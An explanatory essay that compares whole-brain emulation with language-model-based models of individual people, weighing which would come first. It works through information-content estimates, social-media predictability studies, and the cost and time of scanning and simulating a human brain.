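# Whole-brain emulation or statistical models of individual people: which route to human-like AI comes first

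## Two routes to a human-like AI, and the argument that one is shorter

The two main proposals for making software that thinks and acts like a particular person are whole-brain emulation and person models. In whole-brain emulation, a laboratory scans the structure of the person's brain in fine detail, and a computer simulates that structure. A person model is a statistical model that learns from records of what someone has written, said and chosen to predict what they would say or choose next.

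The roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) described both routes a few paragraphs apart in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. In the first, a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with simulations, either about a hundred neurons at a time or after scanning the whole brain at once. In the second, which Moravec offered as an alternative for the squeamish, someone wears a computer like a pair of glasses through the prime of life. It watches, listens and learns to anticipate its owner, until it can imitate them well enough to fool friends on the phone. Moravec did not say which would come first. Language models have since made the second route look much easier, which suggests that statistical models of individual people will arrive well before emulations. The strength of this argument depends on assumptions about data, fidelity and usefulness, and on what counts as arriving.

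### From a brain to a program

In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, Anders Sandberg (2013) defined emulation as one-to-one modelling of the function of an entire brain. This means scanning a particular brain and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original.

Scanning means recording which neurons in that one brain connect to which, through which synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another), and how strongly. The complete wiring diagram is called a connectome. No instrument can image individual synapses throughout a living human brain, so existing methods begin with dead tissue. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices or swell it with a gel, and photograph it under microscopes. Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images.

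Functionalization means finding the rules by which neurons respond to input and change over time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, likens the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the stored numbers that fix how the network responds. Like weights, a scan does nothing until something runs it, and the rules alone are a general theory of neurons that doesn't describe any particular person. Biophysicists understand some of these rules well and have long had equations for how a neuron passes on a signal, which takes milliseconds. Plasticity, the changes in connections that underlie learning and memory, takes anywhere from a fraction of a second to weeks. The slower kinds depend on the chemistry inside the cell, and neuroscientists understand them much less well.

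In the last step, simulation, the computer stores a state for every neuron, applies the rules to work out the next state, and repeats this many times for each second of brain activity. The simulated brain also needs something to sense and something to move, usually a virtual body. A simulation without plasticity may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it cannot form new memories.

### From records to a program

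A person model is built without simulating biology, usually starting from a base language model, a network trained on text from very many people to predict the next word. The network's weights are random at first. An algorithm compares each prediction with the word that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training on enough text, the network can plausibly continue almost any passage.

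The two common ways to adapt such a model to one person are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting puts the person's records into the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes a book-length prompt, a list of facts about someone that its author keeps improving in response to that person's feedback on the model. Fine-tuning continues the training on the person's own text, which shifts the weights towards that person's wording and opinions. A prompt is easy to inspect and correct, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Fine-tuning can use more text, but afterwards nobody can locate a given fact in the weights.

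Maximilian Schons, a physician who led a large survey of the emulation field, reserves the word "emulation" for models that recreate the brain's internal architecture. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), he calls language models "simulations" because they only match outward behaviour. Other writers also speak of simulating a scanned brain, so usage varies, but the distinction is real. An emulation that behaves like the original does so because its parts work like the original's parts, which gives some reason to expect the likeness to hold in new situations. A person model is accurate only where the records, or the person's resemblance to other people, have made it accurate.

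### Hanson's case for emulation

Suppose a company has a program that runs only on an obsolete computer. Its programmers could watch what the program does, guess how it works, and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or they could write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old one, so the old program can run on it. They could do this without understanding the program. The economist Robin Hanson used this comparison to explain the case for brain emulation in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. In his comparison, the mind is the old program, and engineers can move it without knowing how it works.

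Hanson said whole-brain emulation needs three technologies: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. None is good enough yet, but Hanson thought all three probably would be within roughly a century.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, gave a physical argument for expecting the cell models to exist. A brain consists of small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, each with a limited set of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. Ordinary physics and chemistry are local, and brains are stable under small disturbances. So some approximate model of each unit should be good enough, and a computer that ran all these models together should show the same general behaviour as the brain, if not every detail. Hanson granted that the models might be hard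 to find.

Horgan objected that scientists can't explain brains, so engineers can hardly emulate them. Hanson answered that engineers need to know only how each type of cell handles signals, not why the whole arrangement produces thought. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued similarly in their 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has an early section headed "Little need for whole-system understanding". It seems right that emulation need not wait for a theory of the mind, but this doesn't make functionalization any easier. Engineers would still have to learn a great deal about the slow, chemical side of plasticity in every type of cell.

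In the blog post *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson wrote that the estimate of a century "isn't central". Hanson's main claim was that emulations would come before human-level AI built by the usual methods, however long both took. Judging by past progress, Hanson estimated that the usual methods would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. Scott Alexander's 2016 *Book Review* of Hanson's *The Age of Em* summarises the book's premise as AI being really hard.

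The 1994 essay explicitly depended on that premise, which has since failed. Schons wrote in 2025 that language models had surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks. No emulation of any mammal exists. A reader commented under *Researcher returns diminish* that the post had aged badly, and it is hard to disagree. Hanson's reasons for thinking emulation possible still stand, but the reason for expecting it first is gone.

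Hanson's comparison with old software also considered only two options, porting the program or having programmers watch it, guess how it works and rewrite it. A person model is also built by observing the original, but a training algorithm replaces the programmers' guesswork, so no one has to understand the original. Hanson counted statistical methods among the slow "usual" ones, but they turned out to share this advantage, which was supposed to belong to emulation.

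### The argument for the shorter route

No single author owns the rival argument. Put together from the people who have made parts of it, it runs:

1. Text from very many people teaches a model what people have in common.
2. The records of one person supply what sets that person apart.
3. Such records already exist for many people, and so do computers able to learn from them.
4. Nobody can yet scan a human brain in the detail that emulation needs.
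5. So a usable person model comes first.

Moravec's 1986 account of the wearable mimic contains the first two premises. The device comes programmed with "the universals of human mentality", and its makers add the owner's genetic makeup and any available details of the owner's life. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, Gwern Branwen recasts the premises as a question of how much more information it would take to turn an average human brain in a computer into a particular person. If it would take little, diaries and letters might supply much of it. Schons accepts a practical version of premise 2, saying that the more of someone's writing, speech and behaviour a language model trains on, the better it matches that person's word choices and opinions.

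Premise 3 draws support from the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt's idea of a mindfile, a database of someone's thoughts, memories and opinions. According to Macmillan's page for her book *Virtually Human*, anyone active on Twitter or Facebook is already on the way to creating one. Although the page is sales copy, and holiday photographs may reveal little about how someone makes decisions, the raw material does accumulate without anyone planning for it.

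In contrast to premise 4, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey that Schons led, identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Data for person models accumulates as a by-product of ordinary life, while brain data comes from a few thousand specialised laboratories, one piece of tissue at a time. Much of the case for the person model's head start rests on this difference, and it would hold even if the two methods were equally sophisticated.

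The argument depends on three assumptions. The data assumption is that enough records of the right kind exist. It supports premise 3, and premise 2 needs it too, because a model can't learn a difference that left no trace in the records. The fidelity assumption, on which premise 2 mainly depends, is that a model built from those records matches the person closely enough on some stated test. The usefulness assumption is that the result is worth having for some purpose, and it supports the word "usable" in the conclusion. Without it, premises 1 to 4 show only that somebody can build a person model of some quality today, which is true but not very interesting. Premise 4 describes the state of neuroscience and needs none of these assumptions, and few people dispute it.

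### People in general and one person in particular

Premise 1 is already largely true. As the essay *LLMs roleplay characters* explains, a base model can complete a text well only if it picks up who the author is and why they would write it. *The Bleeding Mind* gives the stronger thesis, known as simulator theory, that "the best way to predict a person is to simulate a person". It says the thesis has held up surprisingly well, but stresses that the characters a language model produces differ from people in deep ways that the thesis does not predict.

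A base model is a model of people in general, and its successes are easily mistaken for knowledge of an individual. For example, a sixty-year-old dairy farmer might write to the local paper about a planned bypass. Given that description and the opening sentence, a base model could write a convincing letter, with the right complaints about the council and the price of land. The letter would probably oppose the road. But the real farmer might support it because it would take lorries away from a grandchild's school. The model would then be right about nearly everything except what was particular to this farmer. A high score alone may reflect only that people are alike, so the fair test of a person model is how much better it does with someone's records than with a one-line description of them.

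The distinction also applies to emulation. The 2026 memo notes that the usual forecasts for a human emulation seem to be about a generic brain, built without aiming to preserve anyone's personality. Branwen's *WBE and DRL*, which in 2018 described it as plausible that a network imitating human brains could reach general AI long before emulation, was also about brains in general. A model of one named person is therefore not directly comparable to a generic emulation.

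Branwen also raises the possibility that, if people differ little, laboratories might map one brain in detail and use coarser methods for everyone after that. Premises 1 and 2 would then support emulation too, with the scanned brain in place of the base model, though laboratories would still have to complete that first detailed scan.

### Who expected what

Before language models, people who asked which would come first mostly compared emulation with AI designed from scratch, and modelling a person from records was a side issue. LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* page, last updated in 2021, lists such modelling as one approach to emulation, alongside slicing the brain. The page also cites the 2008 roadmap's estimate that a human emulation was possible before mid-century if technology trends and funding held up. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gave at least a 5 percent unconditional chance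 that its picture would be a useful guide to the future. In a later post, *Why age of em will happen*, he raised this to 80 percent because he thought it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to suddenly invent a general AI.

In *Lena, or the road not taken*, an essay on a short story about an uploaded man, Belkin thinks a sensible futurist of this period would have bet against seeing either technology in a lifetime. Digital intelligence then came from machine learning rather than brain measurement.

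Expectations have shifted towards the shorter route, though people who favour it disagree about which records it needs. A forum post, *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, states that emulation from first principles "isn't happening" and proposes training networks on recordings from brain implants. Turchin and Sitelew went further in November 2024, calling sideloading the only technology for immortality that actually works. *Behavior cloning for alignment and immortality* favours a huge collection of first-person video, which its author considers feasible with modest resources. Turchin replied there that most video carries very little information and that a text description could replace some of it.

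The 2026 memo on emulation and AI states that emulation is unlikely to arrive before general AI, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, and that everyone who has thought about it seems to agree. "Everyone" is too strong, because Hanson thought about it for decades and reached the opposite view, but the memo is probably right about where opinion has moved.

### Four finish lines

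These writers were forecasting different outcomes. Turchin and Sitelew meant a relatively good likeness of a person, while Hanson meant workers cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs. Much of the disagreement about which route is shorter disappears once the outcome is specified, and four outcomes cover most of what people have meant.

The nearest is *passing for the person in text*, which means that people who know someone can't reliably tell the model's messages from the person's own. Moravec's telephone test is the spoken version. Passing is strong evidence that the model has captured the person's style but weak evidence that it has captured their judgement, because friends rarely have reason to ask the questions that would expose a mimic.

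Next comes *predicting the person's choices as well as the person repeats them*. People are inconsistent. Asked the same questions two weeks later, they change some of their answers, and it would be odd to demand that a model agree with them more often than they agree with themselves. The share of answers they repeat is their retest agreement. Dividing the model's accuracy by it gives normalised accuracy:

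normalised accuracy = (share of answers the model gets right) ÷ (share of answers the person repeats)

If someone repeats 80 percent of their answers when asked again and the model gets 60 percent right, normalised accuracy is 0.75. The target is 1, where the model predicts the person's answers as accurately as the person repeats them. The choice of questions matters a good deal, because a model of people in general will also score close to 1 on questions that nearly everyone answers alike.

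*Doing the person's work* is harder to define. The model has to take over a role and keep it, which means learning a new client's name and not repeating last week's mistake. The 2008 roadmap describes a comparable level of success, in which an emulation can fill a social role such as a normal job. Both routes have trouble with learning. An emulation without plasticity can't learn, and a reader who replied to *Large language models suggest a path to ems* expected people to see models of individuals as something like ghosts, fixed at who the person was at the time of training. A prompt can carry notes from one day to the next, but how far notes can replace learning is an open question.

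The last line is *being the same mind*. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) divides the question of whether a person would survive uploading into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. The roadmap similarly distinguishes an emulation that has subjective experience from one that continues the original's existence. Behaviour alone can't settle either question, so a perfect score on the other three lines would leave this one open. Moravec held that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, whatever machinery supports it, and was content for the wearable mimic to take over its owner's life after the owner died. Someone who thinks the relevant pattern is in the brain's inner workings will want a brain scan.

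Which route comes first depends on what people want from the AI. Suppose a newspaper columnist wrote every week for thirty years, kept all her email, and left her brain to a laboratory when she died. Her editor wants one more column in her voice, which a person model could attempt today and an emulation could not. Her daughter asks whether she would have sold the family house, something she never wrote about. A person model will answer, but its answer may be little more than what most women of her age and income would have done. An emulation, if one existed, would be more reliable. Her newspaper needs somebody to run her desk and deal with her sources, and a general AI that is nothing like her may be able to do that before a person model or an emulation can. Her husband wants her back. If he believes that only her own brain's workings would be her, emulation comes first because it is the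 only route that could give him what he wants.

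## How much information it takes to specify one person

At a thousand words a column, the columnist who wrote every week for thirty years left about 1.5 million words. Whether a model trained on them could tell her daughter what she would have done with the family house depends on how much information separates her from other people, and on how much of it ever reached the page. The data assumption gives an optimistic answer on both counts, and its fullest statement is Gwern Branwen's essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*

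Branwen estimates the information needed to specify a person from the storage a brain's structure would require, how much people remember in psychological tests, and how well a few variables predict the rest. These estimates range from thousands of terabytes to about a kilobyte, so it matters a good deal which one a model of a person has to match.

### From 8,000 terabytes to a kilobyte

The structural figure comes from the 2008 emulation roadmap. Its model of the brain as a network of spiking neurons, units that send each other brief pulses, has 10¹⁵ connections. At 8 bytes each, they take up 8,000 terabytes, or 6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Such estimates vary widely. AI Impacts (2015) estimated 10 to 100 terabytes, whereas Nowinski, in *From the synaptome to the connectome*, calculated 8,510 terabytes for the smallest of 36 versions of the wiring diagram.

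Nobody could write 8,000 terabytes of text. Someone who typed 100 words a minute through every waking moment of a long life would produce about 2.8 billion words, or 22.4 gigabytes at 8 bytes a word. Branwen's essay gives this as 0.22 terabytes, but the correct figure is 0.022, so the gap is ten times wider than Branwen thought. Branwen accepts that written records will never be enough if specifying a person really takes 8,000 terabytes.

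In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, estimated how much information people retain from their performance on memory tests rather than from the brain's physical structure. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and snatches of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would show. Comparing the results with those of people who had never seen the material corrected for intelligent guessing. Landauer then divided the amount remembered by the time spent memorising it, and got close to 2 bits per second for every type of material.

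People also forget. Landauer's central estimate was that they lose a billionth of what they hold each second, so

bits gained per second = 2.0 − 10⁻⁹ × (bits already held)

and memory would level off at 2 × 10⁹ bits, where forgetting cancels learning. Seventy years isn't long enough to get there. Landauer put the net gain over that time at 1.4 × 10⁹ bits, about 175 megabytes, which is some 46 million times less than the spiking-neuron model.

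Merkle considered the estimate good only to within an order of magnitude, and noted that Landauer had not measured the bit rate of learning to ride a bicycle. Landauer (1988) put a similar caution in his title, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The forum post *One Minute Every Moment* raises a different objection to laboratory bit counts. People don't re-encode digits efficiently in memory experiments, so a short string may take up far more of memory than its bit count suggests. This inefficiency matters for the size of the brain but much less for describing a person, because a phone number stored in a million synapses is still only one phone number to describe.

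The essay's other lifetime figures are similar in size once two more errors are corrected. By one estimate, a diligent flashcard user could retain at most 240,000 facts, or less than 240 megabytes. A limit based on how fast people can take in random digits is printed as 8.3 gigabytes but should be 8.3 gigabits, or about 1 gigabyte. Reading for an hour a day for 80 years, at Branwen's rate of 40 bits per second, comes to about 525 megabytes, not the 70 megabytes the essay gives.

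Branwen thinks the brain has so much machinery for so little content because it is highly redundant. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half the brain of a patient with epilepsy, and the patient typically recovers well. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any human, takes up roughly 300 megabytes, which would be less than 0.00003 percent of a one-petabyte brain. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) describes kittens that grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes, which partly reorganised the wiring of their visual cortex. Yet the kittens had learned only that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

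Branwen's remaining measure treats the person as a black box and is based on how well a smaller system could predict the person's outputs. Twin studies attribute about half the variation in thousands of measured traits to genes. Intelligence and the Big Five personality traits predict a good deal about how people's lives go, and a kilobyte could hold many such variables.

This is the weakest part of the essay, because a variable that predicts well across a population can still be of little use for describing one member of it. In a study by Cutler and Kulis that Branwen cites, a small sample of someone's Facebook posts predicted 13 percent of the variance in measured IQ. Guessing the average for everybody gives a typical error of 15 points, and using the posts would reduce that to 14. In the blog post *How many persons can there be* (2012), Sandberg calculated that Big Five personality scores,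 each to the nearest percent, contain only 33 bits. People with the same scores can have different politics, languages and memories. Although 33 bits is also enough to give everyone alive a different number, such a number can identify a person without describing them.

### What ten million words contain

Ten million words is a large corpus for one person. Isaac Asimov had published 7.5 million by the age of 49, according to Turchin's *Digital Immortality* (2018). At about six characters a word, counting the space, ten million words are 60 million characters. Each character takes a byte on disk but carries much less information, because a reader of English can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries around 1 bit of information per character, so the whole corpus contains about 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes.

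| What is counted | Bits | Multiple of ten million words |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million words of English | 6 × 10⁷ | 1 |
| A diary of 35 million words | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 3.5 |
| Landauer's estimate of memory after 70 years | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 23 |
| A lifetime of non-stop typing (2.8 billion words) | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 280 |
| Sandberg's estimate for a brain's wiring | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 330 million |
| Spiking-neuron model of a brain | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 billion |

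Robert Shields made a diary entry every five minutes for decades, producing what Turchin calls the longest diary ever written. Even that diary holds about a seventh of the information that Landauer estimated one person's memory holds.

The data assumption depends heavily on which comparison is fair, because the gap of 23 looks bridgeable and the gap of 330 million doesn't. Sandberg argued for the larger one. A brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons form 5 × 10²¹ possible pairs, and its 10¹⁵ synapses connect only some of them. Specifying which pairs are connected takes about 23 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). Sandberg then generously assumed that two brains sharing 90 percent of their connections are the same person, but this lowered the figure only to 20 petabits. If someone's words and movements revealed 10,000 useful bits every second, an observer would need over 63,000 years to collect that much.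 Sandberg concluded that people who want to be brought back after death will probably have to preserve their brains.

### Only the difference has to come from the records

Sandberg's calculation treats every possible wiring diagram as equally likely, though almost none of them could keep a body breathing. Most of the 20 petabits would be used to rule out the unworkable ones, which a model that already captures what people are like doesn't need to do. Similarly, a random letter takes 4.7 bits to specify, but a letter in an English sentence takes only about 1, because knowledge of English makes it easier to predict.

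In statistical terms, the shared model is a prior, a probability for each kind of person before anyone has looked at the records. The records then update it by Bayes' rule:

P(person | corpus) = P(corpus | person) × P(person) ÷ P(corpus)

If the prior gives a person probability P, specifying that person takes −log₂ P bits, or about 10 bits for someone who is one in a thousand. With a better prior, fewer bits have to come from the person's records. A base language model roughly corresponds to the prior, and prompting or fine-tuning roughly corresponds to the Bayesian update, though neither match is exact.

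Suppose one in five dairy farmers of this description would support the bypass, which makes the odds of support 1 to 4. The model is then given an old letter from the farmer complaining about lorries outside the primary school, which a supporter is, say, eight times as likely as an opponent to have written. Multiplying the odds by eight gives 2 to 1 in favour, so the model now predicts support. The letter provided only 3 bits of evidence (log₂ 8), which was enough because the prior had already settled nearly everything else about the farmer.

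Much of what Landauer counted is also part of the prior. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated that an English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the language, most of them about word meanings. English speakers share nearly all of this information, along with knowledge such as the layout of a supermarket and the plot of *Cinderella*. So the gap of 23 overstates how much information a person's records must provide.

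But the corpus also holds less about its author than its 60 million bits suggest. On average, what it carries is

information about the author = H(corpus) − H(corpus | author)

where H is the number of bits it takes to encode the text. The first term is the cost for someone who knows only how people in general write, and the second is the cost for someone who knows this author perfectly. Suppose perfect knowledge of an author reduced the cost from 1 bit per character to 0.9. Ten million words would then carry 6 million bits about the author. The other 54 million would concern the week's news, the subject in hand and chance.

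Nobody has measured how many bits distinguish one person from everyone else. Turchin guesses that about 10 megabytes of text would cover the memories that are unique, valuable and predictive, out of roughly a gigabyte of conscious memory. The guess is reasonable, but the reduction is based on little more than the fact that much of what people remember is trivial or common. The shared-prior argument shows that we don't need to capture the petabits, but it doesn't establish that what we do need is small enough for an ordinary archive.

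### Working back from the text to the person

Even if a short description of someone exists, their writing may not reveal it. Turchin treats the task as an inverse problem, in which an observer has to work out a function from its outputs. The numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 fit the obvious rule, x², but they also fit x² + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4)(x−5), which gives 156 instead of 36 as the sixth number.

Choosing the simplest rule works for squares because x² is much shorter than a long list of squares. Turchin thinks a brain's description, by contrast, is longer than the record of its behaviour. Turchin estimates the description at 10¹⁶ bytes, some 5,000 times the roughly 2 × 10¹² bytes that a lifetime of speech and movement comes to at a kilobyte per second. Turchin therefore agrees with Sandberg that behaviour can't reveal a connectome, and aims instead for any function that produces the same behaviour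 to within some error. This is a far easier target, because much of what people do is habit or chance, and it is enough for passing as the person in text. The difficulty comes when someone asks about a situation unlike any in the records, such as winning a million dollars, where Turchin admits to not knowing how he would react himself.

Some traces can also be used to identify a person but not to explain how that person works. Turchin compares these to a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a file but infeasible to turn back into the file. For example, a bank can recognise a customer's signature without knowing how the customer's hand and brain produce it. Pet phrases and punctuation may be traces of the same kind.

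More text doesn't always help either. Two women might write the same columns in praise of thrift, one because she grew up poor and the other because her editor liked the subject. P(corpus | person) is then equal for both, so the columns don't change the prior odds between them, and neither would another thousand of the same kind. If the daughter asks about the house, and the answer depends on which of the two women her mother was, she can't learn it from the columns.

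When a model of a person is uncertain about some fact, a bank statement might settle it, or one good question asked while the person was alive. A yes-or-no question yields a full bit when the model gives both answers equal probability, and almost nothing when it already gives one answer a probability near 1. Turchin advises collecting facts that rule out as much as possible of the range of minds a person might have. Branwen considers intelligence and personality tests far more informative for the effort than recording the state of some neurons. The size of an archive is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. Sandberg calculated that 15 emails a day of 30 kilobytes each amount to 41 bits per second around the clock, but much of that is computer-generated header text.

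### What leaves no trace

Zheng and Meister reviewed nearly a century of measurements and found that people take in about 10⁹ bits per second through their senses but act on only about 10. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which at 1 bit each is 10 bits per second. The rates for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and playing the video game StarCraft are similar. According to Scientific American, they calculated that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit on a small thumb drive.

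*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) stresses that the 10 bits count only the distinctions that change the outcome of a task. Which key the typist presses counts, but how hard she presses it doesn't. This is the right way to count for predicting text, but it leaves out a lot if the goal is to capture everything about a person, and it doesn't cover tasks they never performed while being recorded. So a person model may have more to capture than the 10 bits suggest.

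Perception is the hardest part of a person to capture. Sandberg points out that hearing a piece of music depends on the details of someone's ears and brain, so playing the same recording to another system is unlikely to recreate the experience. Skill is nearly as hard, because a violinist's letters might describe every concert she gave and contain nothing that would help a model play the violin.

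Branwen argues that people forget most of their early childhood and remain themselves, so a memory they can't easily recall is probably not essential. Anything that did shape them should have visible effects. If abusive parents left someone unable to form romantic relationships, the records will show none, and a model can predict that there won't be any without knowing about the abuse. This seems right for influences that act often, but the argument fails for a memory that affects only one decision. A man may think about his brother's drowning every day, never write about it, and refuse to let his own son learn to sail. Until sailing comes up, a model can't use his email to distinguish him from a father who would say yes.

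Most people write far less than Asimov did. Branwen estimates that keeping a diary for ten minutes a day over sixty years would produce less than 2 megabytes of text, which is at most 2 million bits at 1 bit per character. Very few people write even that much. For everyone else, the raw material is messages and posts, and it is unclear how much of a person can be specified from those.

### How far friends' posts predict a person's own

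*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) examined the posts of 927 Twitter users and of the 15 accounts each user mentioned most often. The average account contributed about 2,200 posts. At roughly ten words a post, that is about 22,000 words, or 1/450 of the ten-million-word corpus.

The study estimated how well any method could predict a user's next word from the available text, rather than training a model to predict it. At each word in the user's posts, the estimator finds the shortest run of words starting there that has not appeared before. Long runs mean that the user repeats earlier patterns and is easy to predict. To measure how much a friend's posts reveal about the user's next word, the estimator searches the friend's earlier posts instead of the user's own.

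Given only a typical user's past posts, the next word had an entropy of about 6.6 bits, equivalent to a random choice among 97 words from a vocabulary of around 5,000. An ideal predictor would get that word right about 53 percent of the time. The posts of eight or nine contacts predicted the user's words as well as the user's own posts did. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of contacts gave a maximum accuracy of 60.8 percent without the user's posts and 64.0 percent with them. The main finding was therefore that a person's contacts provide 95 percent of the achievable accuracy, even if the person has left the platform.

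Friends' posts help with the shortage of records, because the friends of someone who rarely writes may write a lot. But most of the predictability comes from English and the day's events. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the real contacts with random users, or with random posts from the same hours, the ceiling on accuracy was still 51.2 percent. Real contacts add nearly 10 points, and the person's own posts only about 3 more. Some of what their own posts add is also short-lived. Hiding the most recent four hours of a user's writing lowered predictability by 1.4 points, a loss that probably reflects the conversation they were in more than their character.

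Next-word accuracy gives the same weight to "the" as to a word that reveals an opinion, such as "support" or "oppose" in the farmer's letter, so the 95 percent figure doesn't mean that friends account for 95 percent of who a person is. Current language models might exceed these figures, because they are trained on far more text than the estimator had.

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) raises the question of whether, in these results, friends carry information about each other or are merely alike. Location data suggest that likeness explains a good deal of what friends' movements reveal about each other. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) compares people's friends with strangers who happened to visit the same places. On Gowalla, an app on which users reported where they were, the top-ranked friend's movements gave a typical predictability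 of 24 percent, and the top-ranked stranger's gave 15 percent. Seven strangers together matched the friend. A model could therefore learn a fair amount about someone from similar people who have never met them. But the user's own past movements gave more, an average of 39 percent.

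## What it would take to scan and run a human brain

Much of what the columnist never wrote down and her friends never posted probably left a trace in her brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case to show what an emulation would add. If someone asks a language model trained on a diary about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make something up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it wasn't there.

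Estimates of when anyone could emulate a human brain range from the 2040s to the end of the century, and most of them don't account for emulating the brain's ability to learn.

### When, and for how much

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the date when a human brain could be emulated depends on how much detail the emulation needs. They estimated that simulating the brain as a network of simple spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations per second. Modelling the electrical activity within each neuron would take 10²², and adding the cell's metabolism would take 10²⁵. They expected a million-dollar computer to reach these speeds in 2019, 2033 and 2044 respectively, at the earliest.

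Computers are well behind that schedule. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on LessWrong in April 2026 by an author known only as djbinder, puts the useful speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip, at 67 trillion operations per second. Even the simplest of the three models would therefore need about 15,000 of these chips. At the memo's price of $2 an hour per chip, a million dollars would rent them for about a day and a half. The dates in the schedule were also only for the computer, not for the scan it would run.

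In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons estimated that if laboratories first succeed with an animal that has under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars. A first human emulation might follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons called these figures optimistic. The cost could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which extends the range to the late 2090s. Sandberg's median date of 2064, cited in *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, falls within that range.

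The same essay puts a first human connectome at about $100 billion, which is more than the "tens of billions" for the finished emulation. The $100 billion assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, so the two figures are consistent only if prices fall. The cost of mapping one neuron has already fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in small animals today. It would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars.

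Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because laboratories will have to combine data from many brains to get enough. A generic emulation would not be able to tell the columnist's daughter what she wants to know about the house.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses in 1.2 million cubic millimetres of tissue. djbinder allows 100 bits for each synapse, or 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits (about 2 petabytes) in total, which is close to Sandberg's estimate for the wiring. Telling synapses apart takes a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres. At 10 nanometres, the brain divides into 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels (three-dimensional pixels). At one byte per voxel, a laboratory would collect about half a million bytes of images for every byte of wiring data.

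Zanichelli and colleagues first estimated that storing the images from a human brain scan would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). The summary of their final version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives 1 to 1.4 zettabytes. Storing one byte per voxel instead of two would account for the difference. Even after hundredfold compression, keeping the images for a year would cost about $2.4 billion at ordinary cloud prices.

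The established way to take the images is electron microscopy. Technicians would cut the brain into perhaps 30 to 40 million sections, each about 30 nanometres thick. The best microscopes image up to 200 million voxels per second, and a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so

microscope-years = 1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 190,000

Scanning a human brain in five years would take 38,000 electron microscopes running continuously. Each costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and djbinder puts the total at around $100 billion. The images would also show only shapes, and two receptor proteins can look the same under an electron microscope but make a synapse behave quite differently.

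Expansion microscopy avoids this problem. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it 16 to 24 times in each direction, so the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can then stain four to six proteins at a time with fluorescent antibodies to see which receptors each synapse has. But the best version so far, LICONN, took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, more than with electron microscopy.

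A different light microscope, ExA-SPIM, collects voxels 56 times faster, but its resolution is too low to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, the requirement would drop to 16,000 microscope-years, and the microscopes would cost about $4 billion, the lowest serious estimate for scanning a human brain.

Preparing the brain would be laborious but not an enormous task. djbinder imagines cutting it into 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre across, and employing 1,000 to 2,000 people for a year to embed, swell and stain them. According to the memo's appendices, mostly written by the AI model Claude, each cube would swell to 16 centimetres and the gels would fill 10 to 20 rooms. But a one-millimetre cube that swells to 16 times its width is 16 millimetres across, so the 6,500 cubes in preparation at any moment would take up about 27 litres.

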